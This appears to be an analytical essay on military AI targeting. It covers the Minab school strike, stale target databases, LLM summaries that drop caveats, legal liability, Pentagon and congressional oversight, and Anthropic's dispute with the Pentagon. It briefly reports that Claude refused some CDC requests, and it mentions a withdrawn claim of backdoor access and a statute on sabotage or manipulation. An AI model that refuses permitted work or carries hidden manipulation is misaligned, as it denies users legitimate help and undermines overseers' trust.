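Now suppose the pictures are seven years old. They show a guardhouse with no door onto the road and no queue, so nothing in them looks wrong. Their date should still worry the reviewer, because nobody has shown what the site looks like now. For a fixed site, getting a newer picture may take minutes if one is already in an archive. Orenstein considers reasonably current data the minimum the law requires. He finds it difficult to reconcile using years-old data with doing "everything feasible" when forces can observe the site and unclassified images show the change. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Minab within two weeks of the strike.

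A deadline or bad weather can limit which checks are feasible. If cloud hid the compound for a week, the reviewer might not be able to get a new satellite picture, and if a launcher in the yard was about to fire, there would be little time to wait for one. The old picture would still be no better as evidence. The commander would have to decide whether the remaining evidence was enough, and any doubt about the small building would weigh against attacking it.

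The hardest case is an LLM summary that reads "The shed contains rockets" and cites two reports that the reviewer isn't cleared to open. The law has never required every reviewer to read raw intelligence. Relying on an analyst can be reasonable because the analyst has read the reports, knows how to express doubt and can answer questions. A reviewer has less reason to trust an LLM's summary, because LLMs often drop qualifying words, as the hospital test showed.

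A reviewer who knows this can't safely assume that the reports are as certain as the summary. The reviewer can ask someone with clearance to open them, which might take ten minutes of the hour. If the reports contain the word "may" and rest on an informant of unknown reliability, the evidence is much weaker than it looked. If nobody can open them in time, the summary is a lead that still needs verification. An agency could make relying on the summary more reasonable by testing the tool and showing that it keeps, for instance, 99% of such caveats. This answer is less settled than the other two, since no court seems to have ruled on a reviewer's reliance on an LLM summary.

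### When software makes more checks feasible

AI can also help a commander comply with the law. A person might need weeks to compare 1,000 proposed targets with a current map of schools and clinics, while a program might need an hour. Once a headquarters has such a program, the comparison is feasible, and a commander who skips it needs a good reason. Crootof notes that the Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm told forces to use AI tools to minimise risk.

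In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo, a researcher in The Hague, writes that targeting platforms let planners choose their datasets and include functions to flag the age of data and prompt further checks. She argues that if staff used such a platform for the Minab strike but failed to configure it properly, that failure itself violated the duty to take precautions.

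Her argument about the law is persuasive, but she may have overestimated the software. She was writing in March 2026, before officials said that staff had wrongly believed Maven flagged stale records. If Maven lacked that function in February, nobody could have switched it on. That excuse would be much weaker today, because Palantir's later changes have made more checking feasible.

### Deadlines that commanders set themselves

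Faster software can also lower the standard that commanders are held to in practice. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that if high-speed operations become normal, people may judge a "reasonable" commander by what is usual at that speed. A check that every headquarters has stopped making could then seem infeasible, and more civilian deaths could pass as honest mistakes. They add that the faster pace does not release armed forces from their duties, and they defend the delays that the software is meant to remove, because people use that time to verify and doubt.

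Whether a check is feasible depends partly on the time available, which the commander often decides. The fifty reviewers in the earlier example could spend 40 minutes checking each of 600 targets a day, but not each of 1,000, so the check stops being feasible when the commander chooses the larger number. If commanders could make that choice without legal scrutiny, they could reduce their duty to verify by ordering more strikes.

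Commanders can reasonably argue for speed because a large opening attack may destroy missiles that would otherwise kill people the next day, and the definition of feasible precautions allows for military considerations. Those considerations can justify a hurried review of a target that will soon move, but not of every building on the list. The better reading is that a commander who sets a deadline for review needs a military reason for it at each target, and the total workload is not such a reason.

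The time staff had before the deadline also matters. Woodcock and Dorsey describe a documentary in which a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency says that colleagues routinely warned senior staff about records that had gone years without review. Internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. The analyst also says that his colleagues had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, and that the agency's leaders considered the level of maintenance acceptable. If this one man's account is accurate, the time pressure of February 2026 can't excuse years of failure to check the records.

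### The UN mission's finding on Minab

On 17 September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This is the most serious legal finding about the strike so far, though a criminal conviction would require a higher standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the Human Rights Council set up the mission in 2022 and that its members are independent experts, chaired by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain. The mission cannot bring cases, but courts can use its findings.

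The mission's experts concluded that the school was clearly identifiable and found no evidence of military use. They also determined that it was the intended point of impact, which ruled out a stray missile or accidental damage from an attack on the base next door. According to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, the mission considered it worse than negligence that the targeting databases had not been updated and that the building had not been confirmed as a military objective. It concluded that the United States had directed the strikes "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly. The Indian Express' *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran* adds that the mission took into account the "deprioritisation" of civilian harm mitigation, expressed in public statements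 by the president and the defense secretary.

The White House called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense" and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department gave the report no credibility, noting that the United States had withdrawn from the council. Neither reply, as reported, addressed the evidence about the database. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" purposefully attacked the school, but a finding of recklessness doesn't require purpose.

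Independent lawyers criticised the report too. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) criticises the report's analysis, although the paper's author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

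One problem is that the mission labelled the crime at Minab an indiscriminate attack, although the missiles were aimed precisely at one building. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) lists attacks "not directed at a known military objective" among the indiscriminate attacks that the law forbids. The mission's label makes sense if this covers an attack on an unconfirmed target, but less sense if the law only requires that staff sincerely believed they were aiming at a naval facility.

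The larger problem is awareness, because recklessness means knowingly taking a risk and a criminal court would need to find a person who knew about it. The analyst who noticed changes at the site in 2019 did not approve the strike, and the analyst's remarks never reached the commanders who did. The mission had little chance of finding out who knew what, because the United States did not answer its requests for information.

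General knowledge that the database was unreliable may be easier to prove. Suppose a commander knows that 1% of records are wrong and approves 1,000 targets. The risk at any one site is only 1%, which might not seem substantial. But if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one target is wrong is above 99.99%, and there are probably about ten wrong targets. A commander who approves the list without further checks knows that some strikes will almost certainly hit the wrong place, but not which ones. It is unclear whether this legally counts as recklessness towards the children in one particular school, and the question will arise more often as software produces longer lists.

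Orenstein and Bo disagreed about criminal liability six months before the UN report. Orenstein thought a prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, was unlikely to succeed because the statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Bo argued that a gross failure to verify can itself be evidence of intent or recklessness, and that the failure at Minab was so obvious that targeteers could hardly deny accepting the risk. Her conclusion seems too strong for reviewers who saw only a record marked "military", but it would fit anyone who approved the strike knowing the record was years old. The mission relied on the Geneva Conventions and customary law, so Orenstein's reading of the Rome Statute does not directly refute its findings.

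On the public evidence, a violation of the duty to verify seems likely, but a war crime remains unproven. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public quick answers after an attack that kills civilians. Here the Pentagon has added to the delay by choosing not to release its investigation.

### Analyst, supplier and commander

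Responsibility is hard to assign when each person or company reasonably expected somebody else to do the checking.

| Who | What they may have relied on | Obstacle to holding them liable |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | A note about changes at the site would reach the people who needed it | Writing it in the wrong place was at most careless |
| Supplier | The government would keep its own data accurate | Its contract made the government primarily responsible |
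| Targeteer | Maven would flag a stale record | The belief was mistaken but may have been sincere |
| Commander | Staff, lawyers and agencies had verified the target | The warning never arrived |

Each of them could have prevented the strike, but perhaps none had the knowledge that a war crime requires. Under international law, the doctrine of command responsibility can make commanders answer for crimes they failed to prevent. It doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime.

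A state's responsibility is simpler to establish. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* explains that the United States is responsible for violations by its armed forces. A claimant would have to show only that the forces as a whole failed to do what was feasible, not which officer should have opened the newer picture. This suits a failure spread over ten years and several offices much better than a criminal trial does.

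AI complicates both kinds of case. Bo points out that AI systems can be hard to explain and audit, and Woodcock and Dorsey add that they make it harder to trace what information was available and who ignored it. An internal American report reportedly blamed Minab on human error. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, questions whether one can separate human error from software that shapes what people see. If a targeteer approved the site because the screen showed no warning, the screen's design helped cause the human mistake. Bo recommends keeping better records of decisions to make such causes easier to trace.

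Even a clear violation might not reach a court. The law professor Heidi Matthews notes in Tehran Times' *AI is shortening the “kill chain” in Iran war* that neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. Iran could still accept the court's jurisdiction by a special declaration. The American war crimes statute covers murder and the intentional infliction of serious injury, but according to Orenstein it excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks. He adds that the statute lets the secretaries of defense and state give their views on a prosecution.

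The supplier is even better protected. Crootof writes that the government shields military contractors from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the losses from defects. She accepts that criminal punishment should require wilfulness, but objects that this leaves the victims of accidents without a remedy, since neither international nor American law guarantees them anything. She proposes a way to compensate civilians for wartime accidents. Under it, the families in Minab would not have to prove which of several people, each relying on the others, had known that the building was a school.

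## Who oversees military AI

A compensation scheme would take effect only after a strike had gone wrong. Pentagon offices, Congress, the companies that supply the software and, to a much lesser extent, other governments could act earlier, but few have both the information and the power to step in. Pentagon staff can open classified target folders, but they work for the department that wants AI adopted quickly. Congress can change the law but often gets its answers in closed session. A supplier may be unable to see what the military does with its model.

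### Directive 3000.09 and the software it leaves out

The Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before forces can use them. Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive does not forbid new autonomous weapons. Gregory Allen, a former official who helped design it, says in Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) that it only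 subjects them to extra technical and procedural scrutiny.

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Software that recommends targets to a headquarters is usually not part of a weapon. Of three systems at the hypothetical compound, the directive would cover some but not others.

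| System | Who selects the target | Position under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that searches the yard and fires at any launcher it detects | The software | Inside, and normally needs senior approval |
| A drone that marks a launcher on a screen and fires when the operator selects it | The operator | Inside as "semi-autonomous", but exempt from senior approval |
| Headquarters software that ranks the shed twelfth on tomorrow's target list | The commander, from the list | Largely outside |

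In the last case, the missile that hits the shed is a weapon system, but the directive only requires it to go where people sent it. The Tomahawks at Minab seem to have done that. Forces can therefore follow the directive and still destroy a school because a database was wrong.

Senators from both parties have criticised the directive, mostly over its application to weapons. In the first days of the Iran war Mark Kelly, a Democrat, pointed out that the directive's phrase "appropriate levels" doesn't necessarily mean a human is involved when a drone selects or engages a target (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*). On 19 May Joni Ernst, a Republican, said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". The department had asked to raise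 the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Ernst that the policy "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran. No new version seems to have appeared. His examples were mine-hunting machines in the Strait of Hormuz and interceptors in space, so an update might not change how the policy treats target recommendations. He also expects the rules to change more often as threats change, and they could become looser as easily as stricter.

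### A strategy for removing barriers

Hegseth set the department's current priorities in an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026. As Kane and Chaudhry describe, the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. It also requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable available, within 30 days of their release.

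Some of this is defensible. A rule that keeps analysts on a worse model for two years doesn't protect anybody, and Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, agree that many of the barriers were overdue for removal. They object that the department hasn't built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. It missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects. A presidential memorandum of 5 June names "assurance", meaning that systems should be reliable, controllable and lawful, as one of four pillars, but doesn't assign the work to any office or direct any money to it.

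The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether equipment works under realistic conditions, has the most relevant experience. It can see classified results, and it reports to both Congress and the secretary. It can't ban a system, but a major weapon generally can't go into full production until the office has reported on its tests. That arrangement works better for a missile than for Maven, because software can change every week and never reaches full production. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 staff, roughly half its former size. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

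The Pentagon's inspector general has wide access too, and can audit a programme without waiting for a complaint. But the inspector general can only recommend changes, and the law lets the defense secretary block an inquiry into sensitive operations or intelligence as long as Congress is told. In January 2022 the office published an evaluation of Project Maven that covered the management of its contracts, not the accuracy of its targets. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen of his counterparts in other agencies. An inquiry into how reviewers use Maven would fit the office's powers well, but the office has not publicly announced one.

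### What Congress has asked

In March 2026, Democrats in both chambers wrote to Hegseth about the Minab strike. In their letter, House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. No full answer seems to have become public.

Hearings have revealed little more. Kelly asked Major General Steven Marks whether AI was assisting targeting decisions in the Iran operation. Marks answered about one attack drone, the LUCAS, and offered a classified briefing. Asked about human control in general, he said that everything the department buys must comply with the law of armed conflict. That is true, but it leaves out who checks a target and for how long. Some secrecy is justified, since an open description of a drone's software could help Iran jam it. But an enemy would seem to gain little from learning that a person spends, say, ten minutes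 on each target.

On 30 April Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told Hegseth she had not yet heard from him "that you will not allow AI to make final targeting determinations", Good Morning America reports. Earlier that month President Trump had told Time magazine that he wouldn't allow AI to make lethal decisions. Such promises don't specify how much anyone checks the AI's output. Only members of Congress who have had a classified briefing can know whether the department has specified this, and they mostly can't repeat what they heard.

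Congress's main powers are over law and money, but it can also put pressure on individual officials. For example, the Senate's version of this year's defence bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*).

### The defence bill

Each year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy and authorises spending for the Pentagon. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 act on 10 June and included a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. The framework mostly follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its supporters don't intend it to slow the military's adoption of AI.

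The Arms Control Association describes the text's main requirements. Systems must allow a human to supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and must keep records of "target selection data and logic". The operational test office would have to ensure that the systems work against an enemy who adapts. A repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. AI would be barred from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Gillibrand's separate bill would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the text does not.

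The committee would also write the directive's review process into law, so the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. If the final act covers only systems that can fire, its rules would not apply to Maven, much as Directive 3000.09 does not. The bill would give more work to a test office that the Pentagon wants to shrink.

The House bill is less ambitious. It would set up a programme to identify, track and fix AI-related problems across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The version that left committee in June also contained a framework for approving and deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

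None of this was law by early December 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version over the Iran war and the bill's cost. Staff from both committees then negotiated a compromise, and the bills expire if Congress hasn't enacted one by 3 January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that a final text was days away, but did not say whether it included the Senate's rules on military AI. A different Senate proposal, for a command to run autonomous systems, was already in doubt, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

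Democrats won both chambers in November, so the rules have a second chance. Reed is in line to chair the committee that adopted his text. Adam Smith, in line to chair its House counterpart, wants more public testimony from senior officials and a revived subcommittee for investigations. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will examine how the Pentagon uses AI in military planning and what limits apply. WilmerHale represents Anthropic, which has an interest in that scrutiny, but the forecast fits what the incoming chairs have promised. A majority can issue subpoenas, which those who wrote the March letters could not.

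### Anthropic's two limits

A supplier can set limits in a contract. Anthropic tried, and its dispute with the Pentagon shows why a company might want such limits and how little it can enforce them. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin sets out undisputed facts.

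Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Its terms were looser than the public ones and permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

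In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 strategy required such a clause in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Michael mainly technical reasons. He said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. In surveillance, he said, it might collect more about Americans than the user intended, and AI made possible things that existing law was not written to address. He said he was describing how these models behave, not second-guessing military operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

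Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The government normally uses the supply chain risk label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

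The Pentagon's case is stronger than that sequence makes it look. Elected governments, and the officers who answer to them, are supposed to decide how a country fights. If each supplier set its own rules, military staff might have to check a contract before asking a model for a summary. The department also feared that a model might refuse a task during an operation. It cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though the agency had been using the commercial version and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem.

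### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The government had withdrawn its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to the model after delivering it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also thought it odd that the government had threatened to compel Anthropic's services as essential and then called the company a danger a few days later.

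The appeals court in Washington, which considered the other statute, declined in April to suspend the designation during an active conflict and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that somebody may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that manipulation also had to be malicious. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority disagreed and found it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because negotiations failed, not because Anthropic had spoken out. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that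 the test was its conduct rather than its motives.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading seems better. Every AI company trains its own model and can change how the next version behaves, so the majority's test could apply to all of them, and the Pentagon could choose which ones to punish. But a customer can reasonably refuse to depend on a product that may decline some tasks, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to pick another vendor.

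On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it on defence work, but other agencies can still buy it.

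Two days later Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He said the department was not using Claude for "war activities", which does not rule out other uses. According to Freedom Bunker's repost of the interview, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he also said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in Lin's undisputed facts. Michael may have had the stricter commercial terms in mind.

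Neither limit addressed the problem at Minab. Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to summarise intelligence and help rank targets as long as a person approved each strike, but they set no minimum time for that person's review. The opening day of the Iran war could have gone the same way even if the Pentagon had fully accepted both limits.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but said the contract also reflected its opposition to mass domestic surveillance and to autonomous weapons without human responsibility. Under the wording OpenAI published, its model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Because this limit depends on department policy, it could change if the Pentagon rewrites Directive 3000.09,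 whereas Anthropic's limit would have applied regardless of the policy.

In May the Pentagon signed agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Hegseth's strategy required the lawful-use clause in all of them. Outsiders can't tell what else the companies obtained without seeing the full contracts. Having several suppliers also weakens each company's position, because each knows that another can replace it if it refuses a use. They have also seen the consequences Anthropic faced for refusing.

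A supplier has more leverage when it runs the service itself. Microsoft could switch off an Israeli unit's access because the unit was using Microsoft's own cloud. A supplier can't do that to a model on a closed military network, and the Pentagon has good reason not to want suppliers to have that power.

### Americans' data for sale

The clause matters more for surveillance than for weapons, because so much surveillance is already lawful. Phone apps collect users' locations, data brokers buy and resell the records, and government agencies can buy them. The records may carry no names, but a phone's owner can usually be identified from where the phone is every night and every working day. The records may also show that the owner visited a clinic, a mosque or a protest.

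Until recently, the labour needed to profile people from bought records gave them some protection. If an analyst needs four hours per profile, profiling a million people would occupy 2,000 analysts for a year. If software could produce each profile for ten cents, the million would cost $100,000. The law and the data would be the same either way, but only the software would make anyone likely to try. Amodei's argument that AI has outrun the law is strongest for this kind of profiling.

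The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for searches. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) to location records that the government obtains from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think the ruling covered data it buys. The agency said it had allowed staff to search the American part of its purchased location data only five times in two and a half years, but that restraint was its own policy. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act mainly regulates interception, such as wiretaps. Executive Order 12333 and a Pentagon manual restrict what military intelligence may collect and keep about Americans, but the manual counts information that anyone can buy as publicly available. The House passed a bill in 2024 to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on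 it.

The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. But the term "mass surveillance" has no settled legal definition and might not cover a million profiles built from purchased data. The Senate committee's text is less specific on domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills. The committee could close much of the gap by naming purchased data in the text and limiting searches for Americans in that data.

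### International commitments

No treaty governs decision support systems. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, which affirmed that international law applies to military AI systems at every stage of their life cycle. The resolution is not binding and provides for no inspectors.

The United States launched a more specific political declaration in 2023, which more than 50 states have joined. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers decision support as well as weapons, and it calls on states to train the people who use such systems to guard against automation bias. Governments also meet at summits on responsible military AI. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, but the United States and China did not.

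Under NATO's 2021 principles, military AI should be lawful, traceable, reliable and open to human control. If a system is traceable, someone can later establish why a site was on a target list. NATO could test for this in its own version of Maven, which it already uses, but member states still decide how to review their own targets.

### Four controls

Congress, lawyers and researchers keep proposing the same few remedies: decision logs, published error rates, incident reports and independent tests. The logs should come first because the others depend on them.

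The Senate text calls for a record of the "logic" behind target selection. For an LLM, that record could be misleading, because a model can generate a plausible reason that had nothing to do with how it ranked a site. A useful log would store the model version, the passages it retrieved, its full output, the warnings on the screen and what the reviewer opened before approving. For Minab, such a log could show whether anyone looked at a recent picture. Cost is not a great obstacle, since at ten megabytes per target and 5,000 targets a day, a year's logs would take up about 18 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Access matters more, because if a command keeps its logs to itself, no one outside it can use them to check its work.

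Reports on error rates should include at least the share of flagged targets that were wrong and the share of protected sites that the software missed, because a vendor can improve either number by letting the other get worse. The usual objection is that publishing these numbers helps the enemy, and a detailed table could do so by showing, for example, that detection fails under a certain kind of netting. A yearly average across all conditions would reveal far less, and Congress could receive the full table in private.

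Both defence bills provide for incident reports, probably because they seem cheap and uncontroversial. The reports could capture near misses, such as when a lawyer removes a school from a target list at the last minute. But staff might never report an outdated record because they might not recognise it as an AI problem. A report can also end up in the wrong place, as the 2019 remarks about Minab did, and this would happen again if a new repository had no link to the target database. Congress should not judge units by how few incidents they report, since that would reward them for not reporting.

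Independent tests are the hardest to reconcile with a 30-day deadline, but testers can meet it if they prepare the test cases before the model exists. Suppose a command wants 95% confidence that a model wrongly nominates fewer than one target in 300. The model would have to get through about 900 cases without an error. If each case took two hours to prepare and verify, the set would take 1,800 hours, nearly a year of one person's work. Scoring a new model's answers at five minutes each would then take only 75 hours, or about two weeks. Testers would have to keep the cases secret from suppliers and replace some of them regularly, and somebody would have to pay for a test office large enough to do all this.
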